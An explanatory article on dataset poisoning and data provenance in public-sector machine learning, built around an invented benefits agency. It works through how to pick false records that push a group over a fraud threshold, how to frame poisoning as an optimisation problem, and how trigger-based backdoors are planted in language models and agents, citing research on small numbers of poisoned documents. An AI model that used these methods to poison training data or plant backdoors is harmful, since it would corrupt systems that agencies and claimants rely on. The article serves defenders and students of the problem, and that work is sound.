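# Data provenance and dataset poisoning prevention in public-sector machine learning

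## The data, models and prompts that public bodies depend on

Data provenance is the history of a piece of data, including where it came from and who changed it, when and how. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing data that a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Investigators who suspect poisoning need to know which data came from whom, and they can find out only if someone recorded it at the time. Public bodies use machine learning to look for fraud in benefit claims, summarise patients' records, support police work and answer questions from staff. Much of the data behind these systems comes from outside the body using it. Some of it is out of date, and some was collected by another office for a different purpose, so a system can go wrong without any attacker.

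The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)'s *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines machine learning as the part of AI in which systems improve at a task by learning from data, whereas ordinary software follows explicit instructions. A programmer can read those instructions line by line, but a machine-learning system's behaviour comes largely from the examples it learns from, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour.

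### An invented benefits agency

Take a national benefits agency that runs two systems. The agency, its systems and every figure about them are invented.

- A **fraud-risk model** gives each new claim a score. The agency trained it on 200,000 past claims.
- A **staff assistant** answers caseworkers' questions about the rules. The agency bought a language model from a supplier, trained it further on 1,000,000 bought documents, wrote standing instructions for it and connected it to a collection of 5,000 guidance documents.

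Both closely resemble scenarios in ETSI's guide. In one, a local council builds a planning-advice chatbot on an outside provider's model. In another, a software company further trains an openly available model to detect fraudulent transactions.

### How a model learns

Each of the 200,000 past claims is a row of facts, such as the income declared, the months since the last change of address, and whether the same bank account appears on another claim. Each row also has a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Here the label is "fraud" or "honest", whichever the agency had on file when the case closed. The facts and labels together are the training data.

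A model is at bottom a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models that could do the agency's job, shows the steps. The score for a claim is

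p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the claim, each w is the weight on that fact, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of fraud. The label y is 1 for a claim labelled "fraud" and 0 for one labelled "honest". After processing a claim, the algorithm adds η(y − p)x to each weight, where η is a small step size.

Suppose a claim shares its bank account with another claim, so that x = 1 for that fact, and the model scores the claim at 0.2. With a step size of 0.1 and the label "fraud", the weight on shared accounts rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. If a clerk had entered "honest" instead, the weight would have fallen by 0.02. The procedure does not check whether the label is correct. The model learns about fraud only through corrections like this one, repeated over all the claims, and a fraud that nobody investigated is labelled as honest in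 the data.

Larger models work on the same principle but have many more weights, arranged in layers of connected nodes. Nobody can inspect such a model and find the trace of a particular claim in it.

### The parts of the staff assistant

A language model also learns by correction, but its labels are words in the training text, so whoever writes the text also writes the labels and no one has to add them separately. The developer presents a stretch of text with the next word hidden (strictly the next token, a word or part of a word), the model assigns probabilities to the candidates, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable.

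Developers first train a model on a vast scale, a stage they call pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few public bodies will spend that much, so they start from somebody else's model. For a public body, the base model is the general model it buys or downloads and builds on, including any refinements the developer has made. In the technical literature, "base model" often means the model as it stands after pre-training, before the developer refines it.

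Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller dataset. The UK Government's *AI Insights* (2025), guidance for officials who build such systems, describes it as refining the model's weights using chosen data. The 1,000,000 documents the benefits agency bought were used at this stage. They are training data because they changed the weights, and deleting the files afterwards does not undo that change.

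The 5,000 guidance documents sit in a retrieval store, a collection that the system searches when it answers a question. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and does the same with the caseworker's question. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives the model their text along with the question. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so if an official corrects a guidance document in the morning, the assistant can use the corrected text that afternoon, provided the store has taken in the new version.

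A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. The agency's prompt might instruct the assistant to answer only from current guidance and never to tell a caseworker that a claimant is guilty of fraud. The prompt may be only a page long, but it affects every answer, and a change to one sentence takes effect immediately for all staff.

When a caseworker asks how to treat a lodger's rent, the model receives a single text containing the system prompt, the retrieved passages, perhaps the earlier conversation, and the question. Its weights, set by the supplier's pre-training and the agency's fine-tuning, determine what it does with that text. The model is only one component of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface,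 web access and other parts.

If an agency, or a supplier with access to its logs, later trains a model on saved conversations, the guidance passages and caseworkers' questions in those logs become training data too. UK Government guidance warns officials that providers of free services may use any information staff enter, and that assistants built into office software may have access to any file, website or database that the user can open. An agency that turns on such an assistant may therefore have a far larger retrieval store than it intended.

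### Who controls the data and the models

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, divides responsibility among several roles, three of which matter most here.

- A **developer** creates or adapts an AI model or system.
- A **system operator** deploys a model and system within its own infrastructure or maintains it. The role extends to contractors that do this for a client.
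- A **data custodian** controls the permissions for data and its integrity, or sets the policies for its use.

One body can hold several roles at once, and one system can have several data custodians. The benefits agency holds all three roles for its fraud-risk model. Both the supplier and the agency are developers of the staff assistant, because the supplier created the base model and the agency adapted it by fine-tuning. If the agency had only written a system prompt and attached its guidance, it would probably still be a developer, because the definition covers adapting a *system* as well as a model. An agency is clearly just an operator only when it turns on a finished product for its staff without adapting it.

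The table applies the roles to the sources a public body draws on, with the invented agency as the illustration.

| Source | Example at the benefits agency | Who writes the contents | Data custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative records | Past claims and their outcomes | Claimants, caseworkers, investigators | The agency |
| Forms and consultation responses | New claims; comments on a proposed rule | Anyone who claims or responds | The agency, once it receives them |
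| Other agencies' data | Income records from the tax authority | Employers, taxpayers, tax officials | The tax authority for the original, the agency for its copy |
| Bought or downloaded datasets | The 1,000,000 fine-tuning documents | Many authors, mostly unknown to the agency | The seller, then the agency for its copy |
| Suppliers' models | The language model under the assistant | The supplier, and the authors of its training text | The supplier and its own data sources |
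| The body's own guidance | The 5,000 documents in the retrieval store | Policy staff | The agency |

An agency can stop anyone from altering a claim form after it arrives, but that doesn't make what the claimant wrote true. The agency has even less control over a supplier's model, because it has probably never seen the original training data and cannot correct it, yet it still answers to the public for the system.

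The standard also names end-users, such as the caseworkers, and "affected entities". The published definition of affected entities covers individuals who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. This looks like a drafting error because, read literally, it leaves no role for a claimant whose payment stops after a high fraud score, who would seem to be the obvious affected entity.

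### How much AI government uses, and who builds it

The best official count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where federal agencies report theirs each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 individual uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. That article reports growth of 105% over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. The percentages differ because the first is based on an early 2024 total of 1,757, which a later update raised to 2,133, according to FedScoop.

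The total is a rough guide to how much AI is running because it includes plans, pilots and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted. Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in actual use.

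In other ways, the count is too low. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report to it. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report common off-the-shelf products in a separate, consolidated form, so a chatbot used by thousands of employees need not appear as an individual use. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

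Outside suppliers build many of the AI systems that public bodies use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that about 1,600 entries, fewer than half of the total, gave details of development. Contractors had built around 63% of these systems, alone or with agency staff, and 72% of those fully deployed. The invented agency, which has one system of its own and one that runs on a bought model, is therefore an ordinary case. Its subject is also ordinary, since Brookings counted 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing.

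### What is different in government

A private company can usually choose its data suppliers and drop one it distrusts, but a benefits agency has to accept claims from everyone who may be entitled, even though claimants may have a strong interest in what their data shows. People also have little choice about giving data to public bodies. Tax law compels them to file returns, census law compels them to answer, and a person who needs a benefit can withhold information only by going without the money.

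Some channels are open to anyone. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to let interested persons comment on most proposed rules, and many other countries hold public consultations. These processes are open by design, so an agency that uses a language model to sort or summarise the responses is feeding it text from strangers whose trustworthiness it cannot check first.

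The law also limits what a public body may do with the data it holds. UK data protection law allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency that asks people for information about themselves to state its authority for asking, its main purposes and whether they have to answer. Even if a tax authority holds an income record properly, the benefits agency may have no right to train a model on it.

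Finally, public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and the people affected can often appeal. Brookings contrasts an ordinary database query, whose logic an administrator can trace step by step, with an AI system that suggests denying someone a benefit or opening an investigation, whose reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported mounting concern that using AI in rulemaking could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

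US agencies have to report on appeal processes, testing and monitoring for "high-impact" uses of AI, which are those where the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. The 2025 inventory lists 445 of them. The benefits agency could argue that its fraud score is never the principal basis, since an investigator always makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

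The agency might stop a payment in March after the fraud-risk model gives a high score and a caseworker asks the assistant which rule applies. To explain that decision fully to an appeal tribunal in September, the agency would need the facts on file in March, the version of the model then in use, the guidance passage the assistant retrieved and the system prompt in use that day.

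## What counts as poisoning

A false record in a training dataset may be an attack, a mistake or a lie told for some unrelated reason. Two official definitions of data poisoning help to distinguish these cases, but they differ on which count as poisoning.

### Two official definitions

ETSI's standard treats data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack in which "malicious data is introduced into training datasets" to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a poisoning attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". The taxonomy explains elsewhere that the adversary does this by inserting or modifying training samples. ETSI adopted its standard nine months after NIST published the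 2025 edition, but the standard still lists the 2023 edition among its references.

ETSI's wording is clear about the attacker's purpose but less clear about the means. "Introduced" describes adding a new record better than it describes changing an existing record's label from "honest" to "fraud". "Malicious data" is also an odd phrase for a row of plausible facts, since only the person who added it is malicious. NIST's wording covers changes to existing records, but control over training data is too broad a test on its own, because every data custodian has it.

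Poisoning is most usefully defined as deliberately adding or changing data that a model learns from (NIST) so that the model behaves as the attacker wants (ETSI). Deleting records counts as changing the data, because removing honest claims raises the apparent rate of fraud just as adding false ones does.

### Intent, data and effect

Intent is the part of the definition most open to challenge. If a clerk at the invented benefits agency misreads a code and enters ten honest claims as fraud, the resulting file could be identical to one altered by a saboteur. It would produce the same model and harm claimants equally. The research literature still distinguishes the two cases. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, require deliberate injection intended to manipulate the model. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy and other failures that involve no adversary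 from their scope.

Including intent in the definition of poisoning is useful in practice because an attacker picks the records that do the most damage and may try again after the agency removes them, whereas a clerk's mistakes are spread more or less at random. If ten random labelling errors were spread over the agency's 200,000 claims, a particular group of 40 claims would contain 0.002 errors on average. Ten errors in one such group therefore suggest a common cause, which could be a badly worded instruction as easily as an attacker.

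Poisoning requires an intent to affect what a model learns. A claimant who lies about income to get paid is committing ordinary fraud, unless the claimant also has that intent. The attacker must also want the model to do something other than what the body that trains it, or relies on it, is trying to achieve, though this aim need not be immoral or even illegal. This second condition is needed because everyone who labels training data honestly also wants the model to behave in a certain way.

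Dataset poisoning also requires a change to the training data. Someone who breaks into the agency's server and edits the model's weights has corrupted the model, but a search of the 200,000 claims would not reveal this. NIST calls this model poisoning, a category that also includes tampering with the training process. ETSI's list of terms has no entry for model poisoning.

An attempt can count as poisoning even if it fails. Suppose the agency finds ten planted records the day before training and removes them. No model has changed, but the agency still needs to look for other records from the same source. Waiting for proof of harm would be unwise, especially as ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The last part of the definition therefore describes the attacker's aim, whether or not it is achieved.

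### Problems that resemble poisoning

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Someone records a fact or label wrongly by mistake | A clerk leaves "fraud" on a claim that an appeal had cleared |
| Statistical bias | The data differs systematically from the population it should represent | Investigators visited one district far more often, so its frauds dominate the file |
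| Data drift | The data a model receives changes over time, compared with its training data | Rents rise, and ordinary claims begin to look unusual |
| Evasion | Someone crafts an input to fool a finished model | A claimant rewords an answer to get a lower fraud score |
| Prompt injection | Someone puts instructions into text that a language model reads, to override its standing instructions | A claimant's letter contains hidden text telling the assistant to recommend approval |

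Honest error, bias and drift can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can produce the same symptoms. Poisoned data is often biased, for instance, and differs from other biased data in how the bias arose. ETSI lists both drift and poisoning as possible reasons for unexpected behaviour in a system's logs, so a sudden change in fraud scores is not by itself evidence of an attack.

Evasion attacks have already targeted benefit systems. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me, whose face recognition several US state workforce agencies used to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. The attempts came from users trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently, some of whom used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. None of these methods required access to the training data.

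Evasion and poisoning are harder to tell apart when a system keeps learning from its inputs. Attackers once sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. Each email was an input when it arrived and training data afterwards. NIST's taxonomy also classifies what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and lasted less than a day, as a real-world poisoning attack. That description fits the users who set out to teach Tay abuse, but not those who were merely rude to it and so supplied bad data without attacking the system.

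Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. It does not change the model's weights, so an injected letter stops having an effect once the letter and anything copied from it are out of the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting text in a retrieval store, but they classify it as prompt injection. It isn't data poisoning in the strict sense because the model does not learn from the store.

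The same confusion appears in reports about the open web. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a web page falsely ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Pre-training takes far longer than that, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search.

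### Ten false fraud records

Suppose the benefits agency's training data contains 40 past claims from people who rent out a room, 4 of which (10%) were fraudulent. The agency investigates any new claim that scores above 20%. An attacker then gets 10 invented claims of this type, all labeled "fraud", into the training data. The training data now contains 14 frauds in 50 claims, or 28%, so new claims of this type go to an investigator.

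The model's score follows the share of fraud because logistic regression settles when the records' pushes on each weight, in proportion to (y − p)x, cancel out. Let x = 1 for claims of this type, and suppose the model uses no other facts, so that they all receive the same score p. Before the attack, the 4 frauds and 36 honest claims balance when

4(1 − p) − 36p = 0, so p = 4/40 = 0.10

With the ten false records, they balance when

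14(1 − p) − 36p = 0, so p = 14/50 = 0.28

If the model also uses other facts, individual scores will differ, but plain logistic regression still gives this group of training records an average score of 28%.

The attacker has used more records than necessary. Adding six would be enough, giving 10 frauds in 46 claims (21.7%). Someone able to edit the file could instead relabel five honest claims, giving 9 in 40 (22.5%), or delete 21 honest claims, leaving 4 in 19 (21.1%). In a file of 200,000 claims, ten extra records are 0.005% of the data, so they would barely affect a test of the model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack on a whole group subpopulation poisoning, and report that it needs a small number of poisoned records, proportional to the size of the group.

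### The attacker's problem as an optimisation

Choosing effective false records is a two-level mathematical problem. The attacker chooses the data, and the agency's own training procedure then turns that data into a model. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, gives the general form of this problem.

 With a limit of m poisoned records, the problem is to

choose D_p, with |D_p| ≤ m, to maximise A(θ\*)

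where θ\* = arg min over θ of L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **D** is the clean training data, here the agency's 200,000 past claims.
- **D_p** is the set of poisoned records, **|D_p|** is the number of records in it, and **m** is the most the attacker can add.
- **D ∪ D_p** is the two sets together, which is what the agency trains on.
- **θ** (theta) stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, here the weights and the constant b.
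- **L** is the training loss, a total of the model's errors. In logistic regression a record labelled "fraud" adds −log p to it and a record labelled "honest" adds −log(1 − p), so a confident wrong score adds a great deal.
- **arg min over θ** means the value of θ that makes the loss as small as possible. That value is **θ\***, the trained model.
- **A** measures how well the trained model serves the attacker.

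In the example, m is 10 and A could be the average score of new claims from people who rent out a room. The second line is ordinary training, which the agency carries out in good faith. The attacker can influence θ only through D_p.

Researchers vary the limits on the attacker. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) expresses the amount of poisoned data as a fraction of the training set, whereas the formula above uses a count. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) requires each poisoned record to be valid data, which would rule out a claim to the agency that lists a negative number of children. If the attacker alters existing records instead of adding new ones, the model trains on the original dataset with up to m records changed, instead of on D ∪ D_p.

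Finding the exact best set of poisoned records is usually impractical, because the attacker would have to train a model to test each candidate set. Choosing ten false records from 1,000 possibilities gives about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. One shortcut uses the fact that the training records' pushes on the weights cancel out at the end of training. The attacker can use this condition to calculate how the trained weights would shift if a poisoned record changed slightly, without training again. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes another shortcut, which is to design poisoned examples so that each ordinary training step on them also moves the model towards the attacker's goal.

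These methods work best for an attacker who knows the training data and the type of model. An attacker without this knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that the same poison works on the real one. The ten false fraud records required only a rough idea of the threshold and no optimisation. The formula is mainly useful to a defender as a description of the worst case.

### Kinds of poisoning attack

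An attacker who wants to degrade a model generally tries to increase its loss on a set of clean test records. NIST calls this availability poisoning because the model may become too unreliable to use. In an early example from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages packed with words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Damage on this scale usually shows up in standard accuracy measures.

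An attack on chosen cases leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. The attacker gives those cases the false labels they want the model to produce, then sets A to the negative of the loss on them, so that A rises as the model's predictions get closer to those labels. The target may be one person's claim or a whole group, such as people who rent out a room.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017, BadNets, the first such attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then put any image with the patch into the class the attackers had chosen. Researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in attacks on face recognition.

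At the benefits agency, the trigger might be a rare occupation code that appears in the poisoned records with the label "honest". Accomplices would enter the same code on fraudulent claims, and tests on ordinary claims would not reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Every claimant has some control over the later inputs, because claimants fill in their own forms.

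In a clean-label attack, the labels on the poisoned records look correct to anyone who checks them. This restricts the attacker's method and can apply to any of the aims above. It arises when outsiders supply the examples and someone else labels them. Security companies face it when attackers submit files and antivirus software labels them as malicious or safe. The agency faces it when claimants submit claims and caseworkers decide the outcome.

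An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person still labels it correctly, even though the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a different target. An attack on the agency could be simpler. A group might file many claims from people who are entitled to the money, all with the rare occupation code. Caseworkers would correctly label them "honest", the model would learn to associate the code with honest claims, and the group could then use the code on fraudulent ones. An audit of the labels would find no mistakes. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors where the attacker also controls the labels.

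### Hard cases

Activists who corrupt data to deter scraping are poisoning it if they want models to learn from the corrupted version. Poison Fountain, a project Futurism reported on in January 2026, aims to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect training data that sabotages their models. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares such campaigns to civil disobedience and to farm workers breaking machinery in labour disputes. That comparison bears on whether poisoning can be justified, not on what counts as poisoning.

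Some reported poisoning successes may have another explanation. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages retrieved when the user searches, so the episode doesn't show that any model had learned the claim.

Owners of data can also poison it to protect it. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inserts harmless working fragments into a collection of computer code, so that anyone who fine-tunes a model on it without permission gains little. Poisoning 10% of the collection was enough in the experiments, and all the code still compiled and worked. The paper uses "attacker" for the person who trains without permission, but under the definition of poisoning the attacker is the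 owner, who wants the model to turn out worse than its trainer intends.

TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which a free font gives scrapers gibberish while human readers see normal text. Using the font is poisoning if the website's owner hopes that a model will learn the gibberish, but it is more like access control if the owner only wants to withhold the text. The scraper collects the same file in both cases. A public body may take in such material through bought documents or a supplier's base model, even if nobody targeted it.

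Claimants who learn which answers score well and give misleading ones are usually practising evasion, because each wants a better result from the model already in use. Those whose answers are true may only be filling in the form more carefully. Misleading answers can still damage the next model. A fraudulent claim that escapes investigation is recorded as "honest", and a model retrained on that record learns to treat similar answers as signs of an honest claim. This is a serious data problem for the agency, but it is poisoning only if some claimants filed their answers in order to change the next model. An organised group might well do that, and a single claim from the group could look exactly like one from a person following advice on a web forum.

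**An employee who relabels cases in good faith under a bad rule** fits the wording of the definition but is not an attacker. Suppose a new instruction tells staff to label every late report of a lodger as fraud, even when the claimant had an innocent explanation. The employee deliberately changes 300 labels, knows that they will train the model, and wants it to flag similar cases. But the employee is trying to achieve what the agency asked for. The labels are wrong because the rule is wrong, so the agency needs to correct the rule, restore the labels and retrain the model.

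The answer changes if an official without the authority to set the rule slipped it into the instructions to make the model target a particular group. That official poisoned the data through an employee who was unaware of it. If senior managers openly adopted the rule for the same purpose, the result might be unlawful discrimination, but it would be the agency's policy and not an attack on its model. The 300 changed labels would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know who issued the instruction, when, and on whose authority.

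## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack mainly by its share of the training data. Experiments on language models typically assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker needs one poisoned document in a collection of a thousand but a million in a collection of a billion. Under this assumption, the largest models would be the safest because they train on the most text, so an attacker would need the most poisoned documents.

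Official advice still reflects this idea. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance written jointly with US, UK and New Zealand agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the FBI. One measure it recommends against false information in training data is adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned examples are few. It also suggests creating the extra data by slightly varying existing examples. That could backfire, because a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will make variations of those too.

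### The experiment with 250 documents

Five months later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Thirty-six of the models, spread over all four sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, received half or twice as much text per parameter. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

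Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. A poisoned document opened with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The team measured success by perplexity, which captures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens it is

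perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability a model gives to the i-th token. A model that chose evenly among 50 words at every step would have a perplexity of 50. Each trained model continued 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant that the text had visibly broken down.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. No model learned it from 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than twenty times smaller.

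The experiment tested only three numbers of poisoned examples, so the minimum needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean text also grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a real dilution effect from the added clean text. The extra runs on the two smaller sizes make this less likely, because a fourfold change in clean text made little difference when model size stayed the same.

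In an experiment that needed less compute, the team resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, although it required more when they were concentrated in the same training steps.

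### The fine-tuning experiments

Many public bodies control the fine-tuning stage themselves. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

The team found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. In the version of the attack that taught the model to answer in German, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

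The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" because it rises slightly as the dataset grows. In the formulas the team fitted to its fine-tuning results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Other settings matter much more. When the team increased the size of each training step sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20.

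### The argument against dilution

These results support a short argument.

1. A backdoor attack succeeds once the model has trained on enough poisoned examples, almost regardless of their share of the data.
2. Adding clean examples to the dataset leaves every poisoned example in it.
3. So an attacker who had supplied enough poisoned examples before the developer added clean data has still supplied enough afterwards.

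The conclusion follows if the premise about numbers is true, and the benefits agency's logistic regression shows why it might be. After each claim, training adds η(y − p)x to the weight on a fact. If the trigger is a rare occupation code, x is 0 for every claim without the code, so those claims don't directly change the code's weight, whether there are two hundred of them or two hundred thousand.

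The same formula shows that clean data dilutes poison when it covers the same cases. In the earlier example, ten false records raised the fraud rate among people who rent out a room from 10% to 28%. If the agency adds 40 genuine claims from the same group, with the usual 4 frauds among them, the rate falls to 18 in 90, or 20%, and the group no longer exceeds the threshold for investigation. Another 200,000 claims from other people would not change the group's rate. Clean data also does little against a trigger that the attacker invented, because almost no clean records contain it.

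This also limits how far the study contradicts the 2025 guidance, which recommends adding data to counter false information in general. False information often has no trigger, and true statements on the same subject can compete with it. For backdoors, though, the study contradicts the guidance even with its proviso that the poisoned examples are "small in number", because Souly and colleagues tested that case.

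A bigger dataset can be more vulnerable to poisoning. If one document in a million on the open web is poisoned, a developer who collects twice as many documents will collect about twice as many poisoned ones.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws in computer code. The study also did not settle whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. In the study's small tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors, and training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Training on one hundred examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo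 to below 30%. A defender could write such examples only by knowing what the backdoor does.

Experiments in 2026 mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies greatly with the target behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *SilentCall* (2026) needed far more to make an agent, a model that operates other software, perform a hidden action. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but it became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in the 2025 study.

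The best evidence on harmful behaviour from poisoned pre-training data is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then put the models through full clean training to turn them into agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With one kind of trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so larger models were more vulnerable. With another kind of trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

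By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the weaker trigger, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run. The attack barely worked, even with ten times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, so 250 should not be quoted as the number that can make any model do anything. The experiment also does not show whether success fell because there were fewer poisoned documents or because they made up a smaller share of the data, since every model trained on the same amount of text.

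The same problem affects an apparently contrary result in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026). Backdoors in a model that reads images failed completely when only 0.1% of the examples were poisoned. The experiment changed only the proportion of poisoned examples, so lowering it presumably reduced their number too.

Later training does not always help the defender. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes models with a backdoor so weak that it almost never showed. Further training that rewarded the models for good results on harmless tasks could strengthen the backdoor.

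### When clean data strengthens the poison

Diluting poisoned examples with ordinary data can make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never replied in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written in reply to requests that mentioned other names or no name. The resulting model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

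Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the odd behaviour goes with. The name and the task always appear together, and training tends to connect the behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the name makes the difference. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

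Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training pulls back towards the original model. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

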